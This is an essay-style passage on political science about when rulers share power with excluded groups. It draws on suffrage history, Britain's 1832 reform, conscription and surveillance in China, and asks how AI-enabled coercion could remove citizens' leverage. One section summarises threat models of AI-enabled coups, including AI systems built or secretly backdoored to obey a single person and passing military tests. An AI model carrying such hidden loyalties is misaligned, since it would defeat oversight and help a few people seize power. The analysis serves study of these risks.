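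Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, objects that models in which a temporary threat produces a lasting concession assume that institutions are strong enough to stop rulers from regaining power. In Luo's model, no institution or outsider enforces anything. The opposition can sometimes fight, and the ruler can sometimes increase his probability of winning, up to a physical limit set by factors such as military technology, geography and logistics. The two can share power if the opposition tolerates a ruler up to a certain strength and fights if he exceeds it.

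That arrangement breaks down if the physical limit is extremely low or extremely high. If it is extremely high, the ruler can no longer credibly promise to hold back. In between, peace is possible but often fragile, because each side may act on its suspicion of the other. If AI-enabled coercion made a ruler almost impossible to defeat, agreements enforced only by the two sides would not survive in this model. Before the ruler's power grew, a group would need something else that made its inclusion hard to reverse.

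### The closing window

As in Johnson's pre-emptive defection, a group that expects to become powerless may prefer to fight while it still can. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon included this kind of commitment problem among his explanations for war, and Powell's *War as a commitment problem* built on that work. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives an exact condition for a simple case in which the other side makes all the offers. The group fights if fighting now is worth more than the most the other side can credibly promise, which is everything there is to share today plus whatever the weakened group could still get by fighting tomorrow.

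Suppose a group has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and will have none next year. The state yields 100 units a year in peace. After a war it permanently yields 80 a year, worth 800 in total, all of which goes to the winner. Each side loses 5 units by fighting, so the group expects 0.3 × 800 − 5 = 235 from a war and the ruler expects 0.7 × 800 − 5 = 555. Both would be better off if he paid the group 24 units a year forever, which would be worth 240 to the group and leave him 760. But next year he could stop paying without penalty. The most he can credibly offer is this year's 100, so the group fights.

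A lasting guarantee could prevent the war, even if it covered only part of the amount. If the ruler paid all 100 units this year, the group would need another 135 from later years, or 15 a year starting next year. He would keep paying that if cancelling the payments cost him at least 150. But if both sides expected that cost to fall to 50, he would keep paying only 5 a year. The whole offer would then be worth 145, less than the 235 the group needs, so the group would fight. Doubts about what an institution will be able to enforce later can therefore cause a war now.

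How fast the group weakens also matters. If its chance of winning falls over three years instead of one, the ruler can pay the group each year to wait.

| Year | Group's chance of winning | Worth of fighting this year | Present worth of waiting until next year | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 235 | 139.5 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 155 | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| 3 | 9% | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| 4 and after | 0% | −5 | 0 | 0 |

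There is no war, but the group gets nothing from the fourth year on. The payments it receives before then have a present value of 235, exactly what it could have expected from fighting. A slow loss of power makes violence less likely without making lasting inclusion more likely, and the group's younger members may find that their leaders have already spent the payments accepted in return for their exclusion.

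A group could also use its last strong years to ask for things that are harder to take back than money. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land reform and wider education can make democracy more secure by reducing inequality and with it the demand for high taxes. Land reform is the less dependable of the two, because landowners who supported the coups in Venezuela in 1948, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 got their land back. Plans for radical reform can also provoke a coup before the reform takes effect.

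Some people who write about advanced AI argue that whole populations have limited time to secure a new social contract, because they cannot rely on winning one after they lose their leverage. In their account, a crowd can defeat a better-armed government because it has more people, and because soldiers and officials change sides once they think the government is losing. Automated weapons would not change sides, and a government could replace them faster than a crowd could destroy them. Strikes would stop working if machines did the work. A universal income granted after mass unemployment might then last only as long as the people in charge wanted to pay it, and nobody could force them to restore elections if they abolished them.

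Windows for revolt have often closed before. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models people who become willing to revolt when their living standards fall sharply and then get used to being poorer. It estimates that such a window lasts about four to nine years. New crises can open new windows, but the AI argument is more serious because it implies that the last window might close for good. In the earlier example, the reversal cost needed to protect a group rose from 68 to 190 with permanent closure.

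The argument also does not imply that citizens should expect, or start, a violent struggle. In the example, a group with a 10 percent chance of winning expects only 75 from war, so the ruler can buy it off with a single year's payment. Powell points out that the general version of his condition requires a very large shift in power, larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting, and that such a shift may be less common than the theory requires. Power also depends partly on choice, because people who see a shift coming can spend more on protecting themselves. Loans or foreign aid can also let a government offer more at once.

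Citizens of a democracy have a further advantage over rebels at a peace conference. Before automated forces exist, they can still vote on who will control them and which courts can stop their use. They are therefore not already helpless, but they may still have to act in time, and a rule they adopt now would protect them later only if breaking it still had serious consequences for whoever broke it.

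### How well constraints have lasted

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from African leaders who took office in a weak position. In Anne Meng's 2020 work, as Meng and colleagues describe it, rulers are most vulnerable early on and grow stronger over time unless other members of the elite stop them. A new ruler's rivals, too, therefore have only a limited time to press their demands. Some of the concessions a weak ruler makes to prevent an early coup then keep him from becoming strong enough to withdraw them, so his rivals continue to receive a share in years when they would otherwise have been too weak to demand one.

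But these rivals were already inside the regime, and some concessions increased their access to force. A defence minister who could stage a coup in his first year may still be able to in his tenth. Such cases show that an early threat can have lasting effects, but they are weaker evidence about groups that no longer have soldiers. Institutions without an independent base have often done worse. Meng found that many ruling parties in autocracies did not outlive their founding leader. Parties that existed before the regime took power tend to constrain rulers more than parties a sitting president created for himself.

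Formal rules do seem to change how governments behave. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, used worldwide data to examine whether such rules might prevent ethnic conflict directly or by leading governments to share power in practice. Most of the effect came from power sharing in practice. This supports the view that rules matter, since governments would presumably have shared less power without them. But it also suggests that a rule offers little protection once a government stops following it, and it leaves open whether governments keep following the rules after one side disarms, as militias did in Lebanon and Northern Ireland.

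Peace settlements may create fewer new constraints than their texts suggest. A country's power-sharing institutions after a civil war largely reflect the ones it had before, along with how the war ended. This partly supports the view that institutions last, because rules that survive a civil war are evidently hard to remove. But it also means that lasting rules are not always ones the rebels won by fighting, and that the balance of force at the end of the war still affects what the rebels get.

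The rules also do not reliably keep the peace. Proportional elections and federalism do not appear to prevent a return to war, and grand coalitions reduce the risk only slightly. Autonomy for a rebellious region may even increase it. These results are less encouraging than Johnson's finding that settlements with a constitutional share of power were the most likely to last. However, Johnson compared the terms of settlements, and many of the rules that govern a country after a war were never part of one. This difference matters to rebels deciding whether to disarm, because if the government offers them an electoral system that the country already had, they may be giving up their weapons for something they would have received anyway.

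## The view that inclusion often had causes other than fear

The arguments so far begin with a group that rulers had reason to fear. Women are the largest group to gain political power without posing such a threat. Teele (2020) points out in *Women & the Vote* that they did not take up arms against the state to win the vote, and had to get it from male politicians already in office. In 1880 almost no women could vote in a national election, but by 1920, according to Teele's *Forging the Franchise* (2018), women were voting in nearly thirty countries.

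A vote carries less power than a ministry or a military command, but it gives a group some say over who holds office.

Women gained the vote by several routes. In about 44 percent of the countries Teele studied, some men had the vote first and women got it later. In 28 percent, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed it. Another 15 percent gave the vote to men and women at the same time, and the remaining 14 percent are mixed cases, often countries returning to democracy. The countries where men voted first are the most relevant here because men who already had power chose to share it.

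### Politicians who need new voters

Suppose a governing party expects to lose the next election by 480 votes to 520. An excluded group of 200 people would give it 140 votes and its rival 60. If the party lets the group vote, it wins by 620 to 580, so it has a reason to pass a reform it may have blocked a year earlier, even though the group threatens nobody. The party needs more than 60 percent of the new votes for this to work. A group of 40 people or fewer could not give it a win even if they all supported it, and a party that expected to win anyway would not need their votes.

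Teele argues that calculations of this kind explain much of the timing of women's suffrage. In Québec in 1939, the Liberal Party was powerful but vulnerable, and hoped to win with women's votes. Conservatives in Chile expected to do well among women because they believed the Catholic Church had a "feminine reserve" of support. Canada's federal conservatives acted in 1917–18 partly because they thought the reform was coming anyway and wanted credit for it.

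Parties also tried to choose which women would vote. In 1907, Norway gave the vote only to women who owned property. In 1918, Britain gave women the vote but set higher age and wealth requirements for them than for men. Teele explains such limits as concessions made to win conservative consent.

In this account, competition between parties was not enough to win women the vote without an organised women's movement. The movement gave politicians information about how women might vote, and could help bring them to the polls. The countries with the largest movements were among the first to give women the vote, while activists were more cautious in France and Switzerland, where women waited longer. Some feminists hesitated for partisan reasons. In 1922 the Chilean feminist Amanda Labarca worried that women's votes would strengthen the clerical conservatives.

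The evidence that suffrage movements played a part is weaker than the evidence that politicians thought about votes. Nobody has good data on the size of suffrage movements across countries and over time, and Turkey gave women the vote without a large local campaign. Teele also cites research suggesting that politicians in New Zealand guessed how women would vote from ideas about women's character rather than from what the movement told them.

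### What a narrow electorate fails to provide

Members of an elite may also want more voters because a small electorate is easy to bribe. Lizzeri and Persico make this argument about nineteenth-century Britain in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They deliberately leave party advantage out of their model by assuming that new voters favour neither party.

In a simple example, 100 citizens have one unit of money each, and only 50 of them can vote. A government could spend all 100 units on a public good, such as clean water, worth 3 units to every citizen. If one party promises the water, its rival can promise slightly more than 3 units in cash to 33 of the voters and nothing to anyone else. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17. The 50 voters receive an average of 2 units each, although the water would have given each of them 3.

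If all 100 citizens can vote, the same bribe still buys only 33 votes, too few to win, so both parties promise the water. The 17 voters who had been left out of the cash gain 3 units each, and the others lose almost nothing. Since nobody knows in advance who will get the cash, every member of the elite has reason to support extending the vote, even though the people outside the elite have no power to demand it.

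In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, voters whom politicians were courting with favours may lose from reform, so it passes only if the public good is valuable enough to win over a majority of the elite. If there is no useful public good to provide, the whole elite opposes reform, because newcomers would take a share of the same money. An elite that could choose whom to admit would prefer people whose votes are hard to buy with favours, so it would be reluctant to admit a poor group that mainly needs cash or public jobs.

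Middle-class voters in Britain's growing cities had reason to want public goods such as sewers and filtered water, because disease spread from poor districts to rich ones. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32. But many town corporations rented their land cheaply to their own members and spent public money on feasts. In 1822 Lord John Russell, a leading reformer in the Whig party, showed Parliament that MPs from the smallest boroughs voted 19 to 1 for spending he considered wasteful, while those from boroughs of more than 5,000 people voted 66 to 47 against it.

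Public spending later moved in the direction the theory predicts. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on public health. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. While Parliament was widening the vote for itself and for town councils, it was narrowing the vote for the bodies that ran poor relief, where wealthy people could cast up to six votes each. These changes to poor relief make it less likely that the elite was mainly trying to buy off the poor.

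These trends do not show that a wider vote caused the spending, since crowded cities would have needed sewers under any system. Later evidence is mixed. When an 1894 reform opened British town councils to poorer voters, spending on public goods fell relative to towns that had become democratic earlier, especially where the middle class had been in charge. Lizzeri and Persico accept that a threat of revolution may have helped bring about reform, but their model shows that an elite could have had a good reason to share the vote without such a threat.

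### Changing ideas of who belongs

Before any politician could count on women's votes, people had to regard women as possible voters. Teele describes an older idea of voting based on the household, in which the male householder voted on behalf of his dependants and owning land was supposed to give him a legitimate stake in government. During the nineteenth century, many countries stopped tying the vote to land and gradually accepted that a woman was a legal person in her own right. This removed the legal argument against women voting, but politicians still decided when women could vote.

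Beliefs do not explain the timing very well. Switzerland gave all men a lasting right to vote in 1848 but did not extend it to women until 1971. Teele found that when 32 countries gave women the vote, their heads of government were split almost evenly between left, centre and right. New beliefs about who should vote also did not always extend to every group. Australia gave women the vote while excluding Aboriginal people, whereas New Zealand's reform of 1893 included Māori women.

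After 1945, beliefs seem to have mattered more. Every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. It is unlikely that women had become a threat in all these countries, or that each country had a party that needed their votes. International pressure played a part, but governments had also come to treat women's suffrage as a normal feature of a constitution. However, the vote gave little power to anyone where rulers could ignore election results.

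### Fear and the Reform Act of 1832

The best evidence against this view comes from the same British reforms that Lizzeri and Persico study. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in the Swing riots. In mid-1831, voters elected the House of Commons that passed the Great Reform Act. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) uses these events to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution.

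Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared this count with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, who supported reform. Each additional riot nearby raised that share by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier Whig support and differences in local politics and economic conditions. By this estimate, the riots raised the average share from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 48.1 percent. The actual share in 1831 was 56.6 percent, so the riots account for roughly two-fifths of the increase, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half.

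Aidt and Franck tested whether places with many riots were turning towards reform anyway. The riots did not predict how the same constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the violence, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Because the riots spread along roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, they also estimated the effect from each constituency's travel time to Sevenoaks, which was unlikely to depend on local support for reform. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole Whig gain.

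This is strong evidence that fear of violence won votes for reform. But the rioters were landless labourers, and the Act did not give them the vote. It enlarged the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, mainly by admitting men with some property. Voters may have hoped that a limited reform would stop radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. In that case, the labourers' ability to threaten violence helped other people get the vote but not the labourers themselves. If a group relies on frightening its rulers, they may therefore respond by strengthening their coalition against it.

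Members of Parliament seem to have had somewhat different motives from voters. In March 1831, before the election, the reform bill passed a crucial vote by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examined the 466 English members who voted. Rural violence had no detectable effect on them, perhaps because many spent the winter in London. Urban violence seemed to increase support for the bill when considered by itself. But when Aidt and Franck compared violence directly with petitions and peaceful agitation for reform, only the peaceful activity had a clear effect. Self-interest also mattered. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to vote yes, as were members who represented landowners.

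Politicians may have feared unrest even when agitation was peaceful. A meeting of 10,000 people shows a politician how many voters and supporters a cause has, but also how many people might riot if he refuses. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He may have feared revolution himself, or he may have been trying to frighten the Lords into agreeing.

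Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) explain the effect of the Swing riots differently in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, arguing that property owners wanted reform so that they could safely pay for repression. Britain's elites had long opposed professional police because they feared that the king would control them. Reform greatly weakened that objection by giving elected taxpayers firmer control over spending, and towns soon set up police forces. Towns with Swing rioters nearby later spent about 35 percent more per person on police than other towns, though the estimate is imprecise.

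On this account, fear of the poor made the elite want the help of the middle class, who received the vote in return for paying taxes. The middle class had economic leverage, so it did not need to threaten revolt. The argument does not refute Aidt and Franck's finding that riots increased support for reform, but it weakens the claim that reform was a concession to the rioters.

Britain might also have been unusual. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the same theory on two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt. A revolution next door can alarm a government without resulting from its own policies, which makes it easier to separate fear from other causes of reform. They found robust evidence that such threats led to extensions of the vote, and some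 evidence that war did too. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports similar results for Africa.

News of a revolution can also spread democratic ideas and encourage peaceful campaigns, so the measure may reflect more than fear. Still, these studies make it hard to argue that fear was a minor reason men got the vote. The case for other causes therefore depends heavily on how women got the vote.

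### Whether women's suffrage is a clean test

In Britain, Emmeline Pankhurst led a militant wing of the suffrage movement, and more moderate leaders often condemned its methods. Teele suggests that the militants may have helped the moderates by making them look respectable in comparison, which gave them easier access to politicians and the press. But the militants could not contest the capital or start a civil war. If they did influence the result, a group can gain from a much smaller capacity for disruption than the one Roessler and Ohls's theory describes.

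Women also had economic leverage, since no economy could have managed without the work they did in homes and factories. The tactics Teele describes were mostly petitions, marches, lobbying and favours to politicians. None relied on withholding work, but politicians may still have been reluctant to alienate people the economy depended on.

The greatest difference between women and a defeated ethnic group may be that women belonged to the same families as the men in power. A politician considering women's suffrage was thinking partly about his own wife and daughters, and he could expect many women to share his class, religion and interests. In most countries women did not vote as a bloc, so giving them the vote did not hand the state to a rival community. A group that has recently fought the government is likely to vote together, which appeals to one party and alarms the others.

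Women's suffrage is good evidence against the claim that rulers share power only with people who could fight them for it. It is much weaker evidence that rulers would share power with a group that has no economic leverage, no relatives among the rulers and few sympathisers. Such a group would have to rely on its votes being useful to some politician, and it could not deliver those votes until a politician was willing to let it vote.

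### Winning the vote and keeping it

A group can lose the vote in a country that keeps holding elections. New Jersey and what is now Québec were among the few places where some women voted before the nineteenth century, but by the middle of that century both had limited the vote to men. The Great Reform Act also took the vote from some poor men who lived outside the boroughs where they had been entitled to vote. Cox and colleagues note that the electorate shrank in a third of the boroughs that kept their seats.

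Party competition can cause exclusion as well as inclusion. In the earlier example, the governing party won by 620 to 580 after it gave the vote to 200 new people. Its rival would win by 520 to 480 if it could take those votes away. The rival might instead try to win over more of the new voters, which would be safer for them, but it has less reason to try if they are loyal to the governing party. A group that always supports one party may be easier to include at first but more at risk of losing the vote when that party loses power.

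Having the vote can help a group build some of the organisation it needs to defend that right. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that places that gained representation in 1832 petitioned Parliament more afterwards, partly because civil society there became better organised. Places that lost representation petitioned less, so exclusion can also weaken the organisation a group would need to regain representation.

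Parties may still neglect people who have the vote. *Competing for new votes* argues that newly enfranchised women were, on average, harder to mobilise than men, so politicians had less incentive to try. Under systems with single-member districts, parties had the most reason to bring women to the polls where the contest was close. A minority concentrated in a safe district could have full voting rights and still get little attention.

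### What these causes of inclusion depend on

Politicians will recruit an excluded group only if they are divided and expect votes to decide who governs. The contest must also be close, and the party that would gain must be able to change the law and welcome the group without losing its own supporters. In the example, if only 20 supporters switched to the rival in protest, the governing party would lose its whole advantage. After a civil war, a party that courts former enemies could easily lose that many. Rival parties may then agree to leave the group out, even while competing fiercely over everything else.

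The demand for public goods helps an excluded group only if the elite shares its problem and cannot solve it privately. Wealthy families who can buy clean water and live far from infected districts have less reason to want a government that provides sewers for everyone. The demand also helps only if politicians compete for votes, since a wider electorate does not discipline a ruler who cannot lose office.

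Beliefs about who belongs to the political community can protect a group that is of no use to any party, but only if influential people hold those beliefs and are willing to act on them. A war can weaken such beliefs by turning fellow citizens into enemies. The beliefs may also remain in the constitution after they have stopped affecting what officials do.

Division within the elite is therefore not enough to bring excluded groups in. If factions settle their disputes by coups and civil war, they look for soldiers, and a group that cannot fight has little to offer them. Even where elections have long decided who governs, a faction might gain such firm control of the army and police that it could lose an election and stay in office. It would then have no need to recruit voters, and its rivals would gain little by doing so.

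## Whether AI would leave excluded groups unable to fight

A faction that loses an election can stay in office only if soldiers and police officers keep obeying it, and they may refuse. A government that drops a group from an inclusive bargain also risks their refusal. AI-enabled coercion is surveillance, policing or military force in which AI systems replace many of the people once needed. As it spreads, fewer people can stop an order by refusing to carry it out, and an excluded group could lose its threat capability even if its members keep their rifles.

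### Replacing the people who can refuse

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) starts from the theory that elites accepted democracy partly because they feared revolt. Industrial cities made it easier for crowds to gather near the centres of power, and mass armies gave weapons to ordinary men, who could also resist conscription. If machines could work, fight wars and suppress protests better than people, elites would have little reason to make concessions. Garfinkel thought a major decline in democracy was more likely than not in the long run. He based this mainly on how rare democracy had been in the five thousand years that states had existed, and warned against relying too heavily on any theory of what causes democracy.

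*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains that a government that relies on human security forces cannot do too much harm to the people they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. Officials can resist less openly, because laws take effect only through people who use their own judgement. A clerk ordered to strike a minority off the electoral roll can work slowly, lose the file or warn a newspaper.

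AI systems that replaced soldiers and clerks would remove these restraints. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would also strengthen the state by monitoring more people more accurately and by predicting unrest so that the state could stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

Replacing people with machines would not help a ruler much if the machines were just as independent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, largely explains why they might be less independent. A commander has to earn the loyalty of human troops, whereas developers could build AI systems to obey one person. Forethought expects pressure to make military systems follow the law, but it describes several ways this could fail. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask for the systems' obedience. It is hard to write rules for when a machine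 should refuse an order, especially for a crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. A government that fears a war may also deploy the machines before settling those rules.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) agrees that governments with much better weapons and surveillance would worry less about revolt, but doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens have not been noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar al-Qaddafi still needed NATO air support. Ordinary weapons may already have been a poor defence against a modern army. If so, AI would take less away from citizens than the argument implies, though they would lose the chance that the army might refuse to fight them.

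A ruler can remove that chance by replacing only some of his soldiers. Suppose he needs seven of his ten army units to put down a revolt, so his order fails if four refuse. If each unit has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the order fails about 35 percent of the time. If machines that always obey replace five of the units, four of the remaining five would have to refuse, and the chance of failure drops to about 3 percent. Soldiers watch one another and often change sides together, so the five human units could be more dangerous to him than this suggests. But if machines replaced seven units, the remaining three could not stop him even if they all refused.

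When repression does less damage, a ruler may also choose exclusion even if the group's chance of winning a war stays the same. In the earlier example, a ruler facing a group with a 30 percent chance of winning expected 51 units from war and kept 81 by sharing, so he would accept a coup risk of up to 37 percent. Suppose more precise weapons reduce the destruction from 20 units to 5, and his own losses from 5 to 1. He now expects 0.7 × 95 − 1 = 65.5 from war. The group wants 0.3 × 95 − 5 = 23.5, because a war would leave more to win, so sharing leaves him 76.5. He therefore does better to fight if the coup risk is above about 14 percent.

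The risk of a coup might rise at the same time. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Until now plotters have had to win over the soldiers in those battalions, but a minister who alone controlled automated forces would not need to. A president might still give a former rebel the ministry of education, which is easy to take back, but would have more reason than before to keep the rebel away from the army. The rebel's group would then have a spoils transfer instead of a share of power.

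### Allies the ruler no longer needs

The winning side in a civil war may welcome machines that suppress the losers. But those machines could also weaken the ruler's own generals, police chiefs and party bosses, who often hold their positions because he needs them and because they could hurt him. In the model by Francois and colleagues, he gives each member of his coalition just enough to make loyalty as attractive as a coup. He can give them less if they no longer command anyone. Forethought describes how a leader who seized power with human supporters could later replace all of them with AI systems, including his closest allies.

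Ordinary members of the ruling group would lose protection too. Many of them now have a cousin in the police or a neighbour in the army, and a president who mistreated them would have to rely on those relatives and neighbours to carry out his orders. They would have no such ties to an automated force. They would be in much the same position as the group they had helped to exclude, although the president might still favour them out of sentiment.

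Allies who see this coming face the same commitment problem as rebels who are about to disarm, so they have reason to block automation, demand joint control of the machines, or remove the ruler while their troops still matter. They are better placed to act than rebels in the countryside because they already have armed men in the capital. A careful ruler might first automate the forces that police the excluded group, which his allies would probably approve of, and automate his allies' units last.

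Someone also has to build and update the machines. Forethought worries that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him. These systems could then help build later ones with the same hidden loyalty, until some passed the army's tests and went into service. A person with much better hacking tools than everyone else might take over military systems without having built them. In either case, a few people with access to the machines could threaten the ruler, who might have to share power with them. A defeated ethnic group would gain nothing from this unless one of those people took its side.

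### The mass army and the vote

Military technology has made ordinary people less useful to the state in the past. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, many governments extended the vote during or soon after major wars. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) attributes this to mass armies, which fight well only if conscripts are willing to make an effort. Von Knebel treats the vote as a reward for that effort. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote made a promise of later benefits easier to believe.

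In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether war and conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote. Their data, from the 1810s to about 2000, cover 1,371 years in which a country had not yet given all men the vote, and include 47 extensions to poorer men. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. There was no similar effect on extensions that gave the vote only to women, whom states hardly ever conscripted. This makes it less likely that war and conscription just coincided with a general trend towards reform, although 47 extensions are not many to divide among these categories.

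The study also helps to distinguish whether rulers granted the vote to reward conscripts or because they feared them. A ruler who feared his own conscripts should have been most afraid just after a war, when armed men were coming home with no foreign enemy left to fight. He should also have conceded more than the vote, since a mutiny could force him to give up control of the government. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, either in general or after wars. The vote seems to have been more a reward for service than a way to prevent mutiny.

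Governments gave this reward when they needed very large armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) explains why that period began and ended, though it studies the size of armies and not the vote. Before railways, an army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. In the paper's data on thirteen great powers, wartime armies were on average about two million men larger after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. The share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points, from an eighteenth-century average of 1.6 percent. After 1970, when cruise missiles could deliver explosives accurately from a distance, that share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. The great powers have fought few wars since then, so the evidence on missiles is weaker than that on railways.

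Britain stopped conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both kept universal suffrage. The United States had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam, and it did not raise it again when the draft ended. France and Germany later gave up conscription without narrowing the vote either. If rulers gave men the vote because they needed them as soldiers, and would take it back once they no longer needed them, the vote should have been in danger after the mass army ended.

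This is good evidence that a concession can outlast the military need behind it. One explanation is that the concession had become hard to reverse. By 1960 British parties had competed for working-class votes for decades, and a government that tried to take away working-class people's right to vote would have faced opposition from its own voters and the courts, and probably a general strike. Military need may also have mattered less in the first place. Britain gave the vote to many more men in 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription, and women usually won it without serving as conscripts.

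A less reassuring explanation is that Britain and the United States still needed almost everyone as workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing mass infantry. Their professional soldiers and police were also citizens who could refuse to fire on other citizens, and neither government could have run the country against the wishes of most of its people. Advanced AI might remove all these needs at once. The end of conscription shows that democracies can survive losing one kind of dependence on their citizens, but no country has yet lost nearly every kind.

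The same history suggests that human soldiers do not always offer much protection. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than others. Argentina had conscription during all three of the coups that ended its democracy, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Some conscripts may support a coup, and those who oppose it struggle to organise a joint refusal in an army designed to prevent one. Officers' attitudes probably matter more. If an excluded group's members serve only in the ranks, human soldiers may therefore protect the group less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and it may have less to lose from the army's automation.

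### What surveillance has changed

Digital surveillance of populations is more advanced than the use of machines to fight them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains how better information could lead a dictatorship to treat people worse. A dictator usually does not know which citizens are determined opponents, because people who expect punishment hide their views. Without this information, he can provide services to everyone. This will not satisfy the radicals, but it may keep moderates from joining them, and the radicals cannot mount a large protest alone.

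Suppose 1,000 people are discontented, of whom 50 are radicals and the rest are moderates. Protests need at least 20 radicals to organise them, so the government has to jail 31 to prevent them. If it cannot identify the radicals and arrests people at random, it has to jail about 620 people. Each arrest costs 1 unit, so this costs more than spending 500 units on services that would keep the moderates at home. Then the government installs a surveillance system, and half of the people it flags are radicals. Jailing 31 radicals now takes only 62 arrests. The government no longer needs the services, so the moderates lose them, even though the police were not looking for moderates.

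Xu tested this theory on Chinese counties. The Ministry of Public Security proposed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield in 1998, and the central government began funding it in 2001. It started with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not. After a county completed it, the local government arrested more political activists and shifted spending toward public security and away from welfare, agriculture and other public goods.

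Counties that expected trouble might have installed the system sooner and cut services for other reasons. Xu addressed this with several further methods, including comparisons of similar counties, and the results held. The study is better evidence about spoils transfers than about power sharing, because residents of these counties had no share of power to lose. The government cut their benefits when it found a better way to prevent unrest, which is what one would expect if inclusion depends on danger.

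Facial recognition came later. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest in China led governments to buy more of it, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Martin Beraja said in Democracy Digest that the buyers were often municipal police departments. The study also found that the state's purchases encouraged further innovation in AI, so protests may lead to better tools for containing later ones.

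A fall in protest is only partial evidence that people have lost the ability to resist. The data on unrest come from news reports, and a government that watches protesters more closely may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. People may also have become more careful while remaining just as discontented. None of these protests came close to threatening Beijing, so we can't infer from the results how facial recognition would affect an armed rebellion. The results do suggest that it could affect an earlier stage, when future rebels have to find one another and learn how many people agree with them.

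Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments with over 2,000 people in China on four increasingly intrusive forms of digital control, beginning with cameras in public places. They argue that people's reactions depend partly on whether they are aware that the state intends to control them. Digital surveillance may therefore provoke less resistance than human informers, because people seldom have to interact with a camera, while informers damage relations between neighbours and remind everyone that the state is listening.

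Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, looked at six AI systems: a network of number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Israel's Lavender, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They found features that enable repression in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Some systems used traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. Some gave the police access to records that the state had collected for other purposes. If a less tolerant government takes office in a democracy, it may therefore already have much of the equipment it needs to repress an excluded group.

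Sania and colleagues also found that users often failed to carry out the human checks that were supposed to limit these systems. This is a problem for the idea that keeping people in the chain of command restrains rulers. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends no longer exercises the judgement that made him a restraint. Most of the protection that human officials provide could therefore disappear well before the state replaces them.

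### Drones on both sides

Recent wars show that remote weapons can badly weaken an organised rebel army. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the armour and artillery defending Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region with an Armenian population, though it still needed infantry to take the hill town of Shusha. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked what was left of the region, whose leaders surrendered within about a day.

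Ethiopia came closer to the kind of war that Roessler and Ohls have in mind. In November 2021 rebels from Tigray, in the north of the country, were advancing on Addis Ababa and seemed capable of taking it. The government used armed drones bought abroad against the rebels' long supply lines and raised large numbers of new recruits. By the end of December the rebels had gone back to Tigray. But drones did not prevent another insurgency from breaking out in the neighbouring Amhara region in 2023. Small groups of fighters who live among the population are much harder to find from the air than vehicles and supplies moving along a main road towards the capital.

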